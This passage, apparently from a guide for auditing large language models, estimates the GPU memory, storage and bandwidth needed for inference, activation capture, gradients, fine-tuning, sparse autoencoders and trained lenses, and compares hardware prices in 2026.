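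The experts don't have to be in GPU memory, though, as long as they are somewhere reasonably fast. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that an engine called KTransformers runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server with one consumer GPU. KTransformers keeps most experts in the server's ordinary memory and runs them on the main processor. This works for one conversation at a time because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. A dense model of the same size would be far too slow because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

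### The KV cache in three kinds of attention

A layer's attention consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own query. In the original design, every head also has its own key and value. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share one key and one value, so the cache is smaller. The cache per token is then

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

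where the 2 stands for the key and the value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. In BF16, that makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that a text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB on top of the 140 GB for the weights. The model has 64 query heads, so without sharing it would need eight times as much cache: 336 GB, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). The older Llama 2 13B has no sharing and needs 0.82 megabytes per token, two and a half times as much as the far larger 70B model.

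Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per layer. When the model needs the keys and values, it can rebuild them by multiplying this vector by learned matrices. In DeepSeek-V3, the vector has 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position. Since one vector serves for both keys and values, the factor of two disappears:

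layers × numbers in the compressed vector × bytes per number

For DeepSeek-V3, that is 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, the figure that Zhao and colleagues give. However, *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) reports that MLA compressed to 576 numbers performed worse than GQA with 2,048 until the team changed its training method.

GLM-5 also uses sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer selects the earlier tokens that each new token attends to. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the same change in K3.1 Pro, whose indexer picks up to 2,048 positions at a time in 24 of the 93 layers. Sparse attention saves computation but not memory, because the indexer may pick any earlier token, so the software has to store them all.

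Linear attention does remove the growth. In the simplest version, each head keeps one square matrix S. For every new token, the layer multiplies each number in the key by each number in the value and adds the resulting matrix to S. To read from S, the layer multiplies it by the query. S stays the same size however long the text is, but it mixes all earlier tokens together, so old and new content can interfere. Moonshot AI's version in K3 reduces this problem by letting old content fade and by overwriting the value already stored for a similar key. Every fourth layer, and the last one, still uses MLA, which can look up any earlier token exactly.

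K3's 69 linear layers have 96 heads each, and each head has a matrix of 128 × 128 four-byte numbers, or 65,536 bytes. The matrices take 69 × 96 × 65,536 bytes, or 434 megabytes, for each text being processed. Split across eight GPUs, that is 54 megabytes per GPU, which agrees with LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an article by the developers of the SGLang engine.

| Model | Attention | Cache per token | One text of 128,000 tokens |
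|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | GQA, 126 layers | 516,096 bytes | 66 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | GQA, 80 layers | 327,680 bytes | 42 GB |
| GLM-5 | MLA, 80 layers | 92,160 bytes | 12 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MLA, 61 layers | 70,272 bytes | 9 GB |
| Kimi K3 | MLA, 24 layers; linear, 69 layers | 27,648 bytes, plus 434 megabytes per text | 4 GB |

(The GLM-5 figure leaves out the indexer's own, smaller cache.)

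At K3's maximum length of 1,048,576 tokens, the cache and the fixed matrices take about 29 GB. The total would be 112 GB if all 93 layers used MLA, and 4.8 TB, or three times the size of the weights, if every layer stored a separate key and value for each head.

For short texts, linear attention takes more memory than MLA. One linear layer's matrices take as much memory as an MLA layer's cache for about 5,500 tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) likewise gives the equivalent as "a few thousand tokens". An auditor who runs thousands of one-paragraph prompts through K3 therefore gains nothing from its efficient handling of long texts.

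### Batch size and context length

Inference engines process many texts at once, in a batch, so that the GPU can use each weight it reads for all of them. The weights take up the same memory whatever the batch size, but the cache grows with the batch because each text has its own keys and values. The cache's total size is its size per token times the number of tokens across all texts, so doubling either the number of texts or the length of each one doubles it.

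Suppose an auditor samples 100 answers from Llama 3 70B at once, and each conversation reaches 8,000 tokens. The cache needs 100 × 8,000 × 327,680 bytes, or 262 GB, nearly twice as much as the weights at 16 bits. With 10 answers at a time, it needs only 26 GB, but the job takes longer. The software can split the set into smaller batches automatically, so a shortage of cache usually slows an audit without preventing it. Smaller batches don't help if a single text is too long for the cache.

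Early engines reserved enough cache for the longest possible answer, which Singh reports wasted 60 to 80 percent of cache memory. Current engines allocate the cache in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, which cuts the waste to under 4 percent. If many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the engine can store the cache for that text once and share it. Neither method changes the model's calculations. Storing the cache in FP8 halves its size again, but this rounds the keys and values and may slightly alter the output.

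Sharing is harder with K3's linear layers because each new token overwrites their matrices. According to LMSYS, SGLang saves copies of the matrices at selected points in a text and restores one when another prompt has the same beginning. Partly because of these copies, each text in progress needs at least four slots for its matrices instead of one.

### Overhead and splitting a model over GPUs

The engine needs memory for the GPU's own software, the current layer's activations, data exchange with other GPUs, and prepared sequences of operations that speed up generation. Engines therefore leave part of the card's memory free. With typical settings, vLLM can use 90 percent of the memory, and SGLang can fill 85 percent with weights and cache.

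These margins can be too small. vLLM's recipe for K3 describes a configuration in which the engine is allowed to use 92 percent of memory and a temporary workspace of 2.9 GiB no longer fits. One GPU then runs out of memory, and the others hang waiting for it. Limiting each step to 1,024 tokens prevents this. Loading can also need more memory than running, because some loaders hold a whole weight file on the GPU before they distribute its contents. Capturing activations or training the model needs extra memory too.

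When a model is too large for one GPU, the engine splits it across several. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices of every layer, so all GPUs work on each layer together. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different range of layers. Expert parallelism places whole experts on each GPU. With any of these, the weights per GPU should take up roughly the checkpoint size divided by the number of GPUs. The actual figure is usually a little higher because the engine copies some small parts to every GPU.

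The cache doesn't always divide so well across GPUs. With GQA, each GPU can store the keys and values of different heads. MLA stores one compressed vector for all heads, so under tensor parallelism every GPU keeps a full copy of the cache. Pipeline parallelism avoids this because each GPU only needs the cache for its own layers. SGLang can also divide the cache by position, so that with eight GPUs each one stores the cache for every eighth token. The GPUs compute attention over their own tokens and combine the results exactly. According to LMSYS, this gives K3 about 7.9 times as much cache capacity on eight GPUs.

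For a first estimate, an auditor can set aside 20 percent of the memory for the cache and overhead. The table lists the largest models, by total parameters, that fit in the rest.

| GPUs | Total memory | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 24 GB card | 24 GB | 10 billion | 19 billion | 36 billion |
| One 32 GB card | 32 GB | 13 billion | 26 billion | 48 billion |
| One 80 GB card | 80 GB | 32 billion | 64 billion | 120 billion |
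| One 96 GB card | 96 GB | 38 billion | 77 billion | 145 billion |
| Eight 80 GB GPUs | 640 GB | 256 billion | 512 billion | 960 billion |
| Eight 141 GB GPUs | 1,128 GB | 450 billion | 900 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| Sixteen 141 GB GPUs | 2,256 GB | 900 billion | 1.8 trillion | 3.4 trillion |
| Eight 288 GB GPUs | 2,304 GB | 920 billion | 1.8 trillion | 3.5 trillion |

Long texts and large batches need more than 20 percent, and a few short prompts need less.

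### A model of about 30 billion parameters on one card

Gemma 4 31B accepts texts of up to 262,144 tokens. Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B* estimates that the 4-bit versions take 17 to 20 GB for the weights alone and 37 to 40 GB with a full-length text. The cache for such a text is therefore about 20 GB, or 10 GB if the engine stores it at 8 bits.

| Precision | Weights | 24 GB card | 32 GB card | 80 GB card | 96 GB card |
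|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62 GB | No | No | Yes, but not at full length | Yes, at full length |
| 8 bits | 31 GB | No | No, almost nothing left for the cache | Yes, at full length | Yes, at full length |
| 4 bits | 17–20 GB | Yes, with shorter texts | Yes, at full length with an 8-bit cache | Yes, at full length | Yes, at full length |

At 16 bits, the weights and a full cache take up 82 GB before any overhead, slightly more than an 80 GB card holds, and Kaitchup recommends a 96 GB card. But few audits need a full cache, which holds a text as long as several novels, and an 80 GB card can run a batch of 10,000-token conversations. The example command in vLLM's *gemma 4 31B it* splits the model across two GPUs and limits texts to 32,768 tokens, which leaves plenty of cache for a busy service.

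On a 24 GB card, the smaller 4-bit versions leave about 5 GB after overhead. That is enough for roughly a quarter of the full context length, which is ample for many behavioural tests.

### GLM-5 on eight GPUs

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. At 8 bits with scale factors, its weights take about 745 GB. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total, about 105 GB too little for the weights alone, so reducing the batch size or text length can't make the model fit. The auditor needs more GPUs, GPUs with more memory, or a 4-bit version of the model, which would take about 395 GB.

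Eight 141 GB GPUs, such as Nvidia's H200, have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Each holds 93 GB of GLM-5's weights. If the engine may use 90 percent of each card, or 127 GB, about 34 GB remains for the cache. GLM-5 uses MLA, so with plain tensor parallelism each GPU stores the cache for every token. A text of 200,000 tokens takes about 18 GB on each GPU, so the server can hold only one such text, even though it has almost 400 GB more memory than the weights need. Dividing the cache among the GPUs by token position would raise the limit to more than a dozen.

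At 16 bits, the weights take 1,488 GB, and the auditor would need a second server of the same kind.

### Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s

In late July 2026, a user of Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3 posted *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, an account of running the model on two servers with eight H200s each. The user ran the model in SGLang, split 16 ways, and expected about 98 GB of weights per GPU (1,561 / 16), but the logged figure was 102.75 GB. Each GPU also had a 7.95 GB cache pool with space for 308,608 tokens.

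Anyone can check the size of the pool against the model's design. The configuration file that Moonshot AI published with K3 lists 24 MLA layers and a compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 more that normally encode position. K3 uses no explicit position encoding, so the engine may not store those 64. If it does, at 2 bytes per number, each token takes 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes, and 308,608 tokens take 8.53 billion bytes, or 7.95 GiB. This matches the log exactly if its "GB" are gibibytes. With only 512 numbers, the pool would have been 7.06 GiB. LMSYS's figure of about 27 KB per token also supports the view that the engine stores all 576.

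If the log also used GiB for the weights, 102.75 GiB is 110 GB, and the estimate was too low by 13 percent, not 5. Parts of the model that SGLang copies to every GPU may explain the gap. The estimate was still accurate enough to show that 16 H200s would be sufficient but eight would not.

The user let SGLang fill 85 percent of each GPU, or about 120 GB, with weights and cache. The weights and the 7.95 GB pool left about 9 GB of that. The matrices of the linear layers, which have their own pool, probably took most of the remainder. One set of these matrices, split over 16 GPUs, takes 27 MB per GPU, so 54 texts with four slots each would need 5.9 GB per GPU.

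Each GPU held a full copy of the MLA cache, so the two servers together could cache at most 308,608 tokens, less than a third of the longest text K3 accepts. With 54 requests at once, the most the user tried, each could average about 5,700 tokens. The servers took 13 minutes to start, then produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 tokens a second in total for 54. The user attributed the low single-request speed to the H200's lack of circuits for MXFP4 arithmetic. SGLang keeps the weights in 4-bit form to save memory but must convert them to 16 bits for each multiplication.

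vLLM's recipe asks for newer hardware: at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s, or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X. NVIDIA (2026) also tested K3 on eight GB300s. These GPUs have 288 GB each, so an even split leaves more than 90 GB per GPU after the weights. The vLLM team nevertheless wrote at K3's launch that the model "can barely fit" in a server with eight B300s, which have the same memory. A service with many users needs far more cache than an auditor with a few prompts does. With B200s, the team's minimum is 16. Eight of them have at most 1,536 GB, slightly less than the checkpoint.

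The vLLM team's launch article listed the H200's chip generation as supported, and the user had tried vLLM before SGLang. The table shows what each GPU had to load.

| How vLLM split the model | GPUs | Expected per GPU | Measured per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 16 | 98 GB | 130.2 GB |
| Tensor and expert parallelism | 16 | 98 GB | 130.2 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | 32 | 49 GB | 127.3 GB |
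| Tensor and pipeline parallelism | 32 | 49 GB | 47 GB |

The weights took up 130 GB of each 141 GB card, leaving too little for the cache even when the user let vLLM use 97 percent of the memory. By vLLM's estimate, it could handle texts of at most 22,016 tokens, about a third of the length the user had requested. Doubling the number of GPUs should have halved the weights on each, but it reduced them by only 3 GB.

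The user suspected that vLLM copied a large part of the model to every GPU, but a single copied part doesn't fit both measurements. It would have to be about 35 to 40 GB to explain 130 GB per GPU on 16 GPUs, and 32 GPUs should then have needed between 80 and 90 GB each. Neither the checkpoint nor the formula explains the extra memory. SGLang loaded the same files in much less memory, and the formula was almost exactly right when vLLM gave different GPUs different layers. That set-up loaded 47 GB per GPU but crashed before generating any text, apparently because this version of vLLM didn't support pipeline parallelism for K3.

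## The extra memory, storage and bandwidth that internal audits need

A model can run on far less hardware than an internal audit of it may need. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a DeepSeek model with 748.5 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. The software keeps 7.6 GiB of weights in memory and reads the selected experts from the internal drive for every token. This setup is enough for a few behavioural tests. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights by the usual method would take about 12 TB of memory, 500 times what the laptop has.

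Slow hardware also limits how much data an auditor can collect. In *Cascadia* (2026), a server with 133 GB of memory ran Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up about 553 GB, at 0.105 tokens a second. At that speed, generating a million tokens would take 110 days.

### Saving activations

The space that saved activations take up is

tokens × layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and its residual stream has 7,168 numbers for each token. At 16 bits, saving the residual stream after every layer takes 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes per token, or about 0.87 MB. A million tokens, or 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each, take about 875 GB, nearly two thirds the size of the model's weights at 16 bits. If the auditor saves only one layer, the total falls to about 14 GB.

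*Llama Scope* (2024) puts the activations from one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 8 kilobytes per token, 4,096 times the 2 bytes per token needed for the text itself.

The formula counts one vector per layer. An auditor who also wants the output of each attention part and each feed-forward network needs three times as much space, since these outputs usually have the same width as the residual stream.

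Many audits need much less. To train a probe on 1,000 answers, an auditor might keep only the activation at each answer's last token, which takes 14 MB for one layer of DeepSeek-V3. The software can then run the trained probe on the GPU and save one score per token instead of 7,168 numbers. Steering needs only one extra 14 KB vector for each layer it changes. Patching a 200-token prompt requires about 175 MB of saved activations, but testing every layer and position separately would take 12,200 runs, so the main constraint is time.

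Activations also occupy GPU memory until the software moves them elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 would produce 700 GB of activations for 100 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a built-in Hugging Face option that moves activations off the GPU only when a whole batch is finished. With 64 texts per batch, it ran out of memory on an 80 GB H100, even though no model tested had more than 14 billion parameters.

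### Attention patterns

An attention pattern is the table of shares that one head assigns, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to. Its size therefore grows with the square of the text length:

heads × tokens² × bytes per number

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one layer's attention patterns take 128 × 8,192² × 2 bytes, or about 17 GB, and all 61 layers' patterns take about 1.05 TB. The residual stream for the same text takes about 7 GB across all layers. Doubling the text length doubles the size of the residual stream but quadruples that of the attention patterns. Software can save nearly half the space for the patterns by leaving out the entries that are always zero because tokens can't attend to later ones.

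Inference engines avoid this problem by using fused attention, which calculates the shares in small blocks and discards each block after use, so the full pattern is never held in memory. Yu and colleagues note that a capture tool can't reach the patterns without changes to the attention code. An auditor can switch to a slower, unfused version, or save the queries and keys and recalculate only the patterns they need. One head's full pattern for 8,192 tokens takes 134 MB, while the last token's rows for all 128 heads in a layer take 2 MB in total.

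### The link between the GPU and main memory

Saved activations usually leave the GPU over a PCIe connection. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) lists speeds of 32 GB a second for PCIe 3.0, an old version, and 600 GB a second for NVLink 3.0, which connects GPUs to each other. Both figures add the two directions together, but saving activations mainly uses one. The H100 uses PCIe 5.0, which is four times as fast as 3.0 and carries about 64 GB a second in one direction. The table shows how many tokens a second DeepSeek-V3 could process before the saved activations filled one such link.

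| What the auditor saves | Data per token | Tokens a second at 64 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 14 kilobytes | 4.5 million |
| Residual stream, all layers | 0.87 MB | 73,000 |
| Residual stream, attention output and feed-forward output, all layers | 2.6 MB | 24,000 |
| Attention patterns, all layers, 8,192-token text | 128 MB | 500 |

Generating text rarely produces enough data to approach these limits, unless the audit saves attention patterns. One conversation at 20 tokens a second produces 17 MB of residual-stream data a second, and a large batch at 5,000 tokens a second produces 4.4 GB a second.

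Reading a prompt is much faster than generating text because the model can process all of the prompt's tokens together. Replay, in which the auditor feeds finished text back through the model to recover its activations, is fast for the same reason. A server that reads 50,000 tokens a second would produce 44 GB of residual-stream data a second. The link could carry this, but a drive that writes 5 GB a second could keep up with only about 5,700 tokens a second.

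When data arrives faster than the link can carry it, the software has to pause the model or discard some of the data. In a test by Yu and colleagues, saving everything, including attention patterns, at 325 points in a model while it read prompts increased the running time by 575 to 726 percent. A larger buffer on the GPU only delayed the slowdown. If an auditor has a fixed set of texts, the only drawback of pausing is a longer wait.

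### Gradients

The backward pass needs many activations that ordinary inference discards. If part of a layer computes y = Wx, the gradient for the matrix W is the gradient for y multiplied by x, so the software must still have x. Computing gradients through non-linear functions also requires their inputs.

These activations can take more memory than the model. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists the memory per GPU for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs without memory-saving techniques. Weights and gradients take 36.4 GB, the optimizer's data and a more precise copy of the weights take 32.1 GB, and activations take 131 GB. An audit usually processes fewer and shorter texts than a developer's training run, so it needs much less memory for activations.

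Activation checkpointing reduces this memory further. During the forward pass, the software saves only the input to each layer. During the backward pass, it recomputes each layer's activations from the saved input, uses them and discards them. It therefore holds at most one input per layer and the full activations of a single layer. (The technique is unrelated to the checkpoint files that an auditor downloads.) For eight texts of 2,000 tokens each in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, the saved inputs take 21 GB, or 15 percent as much memory as the weights.

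Repeating the forward pass saves memory but takes time. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the repeat raises the total from the equivalent of about three forward passes to four, which agrees with NVIDIA's figure of about 33 percent extra. The overhead is larger for a mixture of experts spread over several GPUs, because the GPUs have to exchange tokens again. In NVIDIA's example, repeating only selected operations that take little computation saved 42.4 of the 131 GB and added less than 5 percent to the computation. Software can also move saved inputs to main memory and fetch them back when the backward pass needs them.

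To search for a prompt that triggers a particular output, an auditor needs gradients for the input vectors but not for the weights. Setting the software to skip the weight gradients saves a lot of memory, because at 16 bits they would take up as much as the weights themselves. Engines such as vLLM only run models forwards, so gradient work needs a training library, and many of these are designed for 16-bit weights. If the auditor has been running the model at 4 bits, converting the weights to 16 bits may by itself nearly quadruple the memory needed.

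### Fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning uses an algorithm called Adam. For every weight w with gradient g, Adam updates two running averages:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then subtracts η × m/(√v + ε) from w. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, η sets the step size, and ε prevents division by zero. Early steps also include a correction because both averages start at zero. Many steps are too small to change a weight stored in 16 bits, so the software usually also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

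| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weight | 4 |
| Average gradient, m | 4 |
| Average squared gradient, v | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Inference at 16 bits needs only the 2 bytes per parameter that hold the weights. The total for training depends on the software. NVIDIA's uses 18 bytes per parameter because it keeps gradients at 32 bits, or 14 if it stores Adam's m and v at 16 bits.

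Llama 3 70B needs 140 GB for its weights at inference and 1.12 TB for full fine-tuning. Eight 141 GB GPUs have 1.128 TB in total, which leaves almost no room for activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert needs its own training state, even if few tokens reach it. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that, for a 120-billion-parameter model, the optimizer's moment estimates (m and v) take about 800 GB for the experts alone.

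The gap is even wider for models that developers release in compressed form. According to *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 comes as a 4-bit checkpoint of about 595 GB. Full fine-tuning would take 16 TB, or 27 times as much.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. It freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

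W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W is 7,168 by 7,168, then B is 7,168 by r and A is r by 7,168. The auditor chooses the rank r, which is small, and α sets the size of the change. With r = 16, A and B together have 229,376 parameters, compared with 51 million in W. Only A and B need gradients, master copies and Adam's averages. The frozen weights stay at 2 bytes per parameter, or fewer if the library can train adapters on top of quantized weights. The backward pass still needs activations.

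*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares two fine-tuning designs for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, with 39.6 and 47.7 million trainable parameters. At 16 bytes per trainable parameter, the larger set takes less than 0.8 GB, while fully fine-tuning the model would take about 480 GB.

The choice of matrices to adapt affects the result. Li and colleagues compared adapting only the experts with adapting only attention in three mixture-of-experts models on two tasks, using similar numbers of trainable parameters. The average score was 68.6 percent for experts and 61.7 percent for attention. An auditor who adapts only attention may therefore underestimate what a model can do after training.

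However, adapters on every expert can need a lot of memory. In *Reversible Foundations*, rank-16 adapters on 460 experts in each of 20 layers have 2.26 billion parameters. Rank-16 adapters on all of Kimi K3's experts would have 26 billion parameters and need about 420 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. Rank-1 adapters would need only 26 GB. In Li and colleagues' experiments, rank 1 scored 68.5 percent on average and rank 2 scored 69.1 percent, so an auditor may lose little by starting with rank 1.

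### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two large matrices. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the calculation for an activation x as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder W_enc and the function σ turn the activation into a sparse list of features f, and the decoder W_dec uses f to rebuild the activation as x̂. With M features and activations of width n, each matrix has M × n numbers.

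Google's Gemma 3 27B has a width of 5,376, and one of the standard autoencoder sizes for it is 262,144 features. An autoencoder of that size has two matrices with a total of 2 × 262,144 × 5,376, or about 2.8 billion, parameters. It needs 5.6 GB to run at 16 bits and about 45 GB to train with Adam. A version with four times as many features needs 22.5 GB to run. One autoencoder of the standard size for each of the model's 62 layers would take 350 GB, more than six times as much as the model. The size of autoencoders that cover several layers at once grows even faster, with the square of the number of layers.

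An auditor who studies one layer with a published autoencoder needs only a little more memory than inference requires. If nobody has published one for the model, the auditor has to train one, and storage becomes the main problem. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the earlier Gemma 2 models, most of them on 8 billion tokens. At 32 bits, the activations from one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 TiB (110 TB), and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. Google DeepMind's later *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

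Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost no more than a tenth as much as recomputing them once. But the storage must also be fast, because training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model required reading more than 1 GiB a second from disk. *Llama Scope* instead generated activations during training because its team lacked this infrastructure. The language model filled a buffer with activations, the autoencoder trained on half of them, and the language model refilled the buffer.

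More recent work suggests that far fewer activations may be enough. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained each autoencoder on 1.28 billion activations from Llama 3.1 8B, but varied how many of them were distinct. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features did almost as well with 20 million activations repeated 64 times as with 1.28 billion different ones. At 16 bits per value, this reduces storage from 10.5 TB to 164 GB. An autoencoder with about 128,000 features needed 160 million distinct activations, which reduces storage eightfold.

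The quality measure was the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduced, which rare features hardly affect. This matters for audits because hidden behaviour may be rare. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs with probability p would be missing from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, that probability is about 14 percent in a 20-million-token sample, and reusing the same sample doesn't reduce it. An auditor who uses a small sample should therefore include texts likely to trigger the suspected behaviour.

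### Trained lenses and OmniLens

The logit lens can be inaccurate because earlier layers may represent information differently from the last layer. A trained lens corrects for this by passing the activation through a learned matrix before the model's final matrix. Training adjusts the learned matrix to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction, so no labelled examples are needed.

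*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, August 2026) presented OmniLens, a method for training lenses on larger models. Earlier lenses had been trained only on models of up to 20 billion parameters, although another low-rank method, developed at the same time as OmniLens, reached 32 billion. One obstacle was the learned matrix, whose size grows with the square of the model's width. Another was the training objective, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's, which required a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Each earlier type of lens also worked on only one part of the model, such as the residual stream or individual attention heads.

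OmniLens uses the same lens design for the residual stream, attention and feed-forward networks. It saves memory by replacing each lens's full matrix with the identity matrix plus a low-rank change, as in LoRA. The researchers trained 482 lenses on Llama 3.3 70B, six per layer and two more. With full matrices, the lenses would have had 32.4 billion parameters and needed 388 GB for the parameters, gradients and Adam's averages. At rank 64, they had 0.51 billion parameters and needed 6.1 GB. Both totals assume 12 bytes per parameter, with no 32-bit master copy.

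The second way to save memory is to calculate the divergence from only some of the tokens. One version uses only the model's most likely tokens. On GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, scoring 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB but made the lenses much less accurate in early layers. Another version adds a random sample of the remaining tokens, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average. It used 8.2 GB and came much closer to the full method in those layers.

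The low-rank matrices made it possible to train lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model. Peak memory was 35.5 GB per GPU with the full divergence and 34.7 GB with the sampled version, so both fitted on the 40 GB A100s. Sampling the divergence helped more with long texts. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it let one A100 train with texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048. The 70-billion-parameter run used 96 GPUs for about 15 hours, and each GPU held its own copy of the lenses.

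Pettyjohn and colleagues also trained 126 lenses on Llama 3.1 405B for eight steps on 96 A100s. The run showed that the software and memory were sufficient for a model of that size, but eight steps are far too few to produce a useful lens.

On GPT-2 Small, rank-64 lenses predicted the same top token as full-size lenses 88.8 percent of the time at the last layer and 70.3 percent on average across layers. The researchers also used lenses to detect prompt injection, in which text inside a prompt tries to override the user's instructions. The detection score is the chance that a prompt with an attack was rated more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. On five classification tasks, OmniLens averaged 0.997 at all three model sizes, and full-size lenses scored about the same on the two smaller models.

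The logit lens, which needs no training, did just as well on these five tasks. Across all ten tasks, it scored higher than OmniLens on the 8-billion-parameter model (0.920 to 0.893) but lower on the 70-billion-parameter model (0.862 to 0.889). OmniLens preserved most of the accuracy of full-size lenses, but for this kind of detection an auditor should try the logit lens before training a lens.

### Memory needs by method

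The table compares the GPU memory each method needs with what ordinary 16-bit inference needs. The figures are estimates for modest batches, and they are higher for an auditor who normally runs the model at 4 bits but needs 16-bit weights for the audit.

| Audit method | Multiple of inference memory | What takes the extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests, log probabilities | 1 | Nothing |
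| Probe scores, logit lens, steering | About 1 | A few vectors and scores |
| Saving the residual stream | About 1 if the data leaves the GPU promptly | 0.87 MB of storage per token for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Keeping all attention patterns for one 8,192-token text | 1.8 | 1.05 TB of patterns for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer | 1.1 | 5.6 GB for Gemma 3 27B |
| Sparse autoencoders on all 62 layers | 7.5 | 350 GB for Gemma 3 27B |
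| Gradient-based prompt search with activation checkpointing | 1.1 to 1.5 | Saved layer inputs and one layer's activations |
| Low-rank fine-tuning with activation checkpointing | 1.1 to 1.5 | The same, plus the adapters and their training data |
| Training 482 low-rank lenses | Just over 1 for one copy of the lenses | 6.1 GB for Llama 3.3 70B |
| Training 482 full-size lenses | 3.8 | 388 GB for Llama 3.3 70B |
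| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 8, plus activations | Gradients, master weights and Adam's averages |

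## Local, rented and public hardware and what they cost

A probe study on a 30-billion-parameter model fits on one workstation card, while Kimi K3 needs about 16 H200s or eight B300s. An auditor can buy the workstation card, rent either setup, or apply for time on a public cluster. Purchase and rental prices both rose steeply in 2026, so a budget from 2025 may be too small by half or more.

### Local machines

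Consumer graphics cards have fast memory but little of it. The current one with the most memory, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB and can read it at 1,792 GB a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, has the same bandwidth and three times the memory.

In some small desktop computers, the main processor and the GPU share one pool of memory. These pools are larger and cheaper per gigabyte, but slower. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB, with a bandwidth of 273 GB a second according to Nvidia's specification, or 301 according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA erhöht Preis*. Apple's Mac Studio comes with up to 128 GB at 614 GB a second (M5 Max chip) or up to 512 GB at 1.2 TB a second (M5 Ultra).

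| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price, August to November 2026 | Earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $6,500 | $1,999 at launch |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $14,000–16,000 | $8,565 in April 2025 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273–301 GB/s | $6,995 | $3,999 in October 2025 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $12,299 with 4 TB of storage | – |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $22,299 | $9,499 for the 2025 model |

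The two cards need to be installed in a computer, while the other three options are complete computers. The price of the 256 GB Mac Studio is for the machine reviewed in Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*.

A worldwide shortage of memory chips explains much of the rise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite* reports that Nvidia blamed memory supply when it first raised the Spark's price, to $4,699. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) gives the October price and describes a new version with half the memory for $4,999, more than the full version cost after the first rise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 65 GB of weights, so it doesn't fit in the new version's 64 GB. Funk also lists a 128 GB mini PC with an AMD chip for $3,650.

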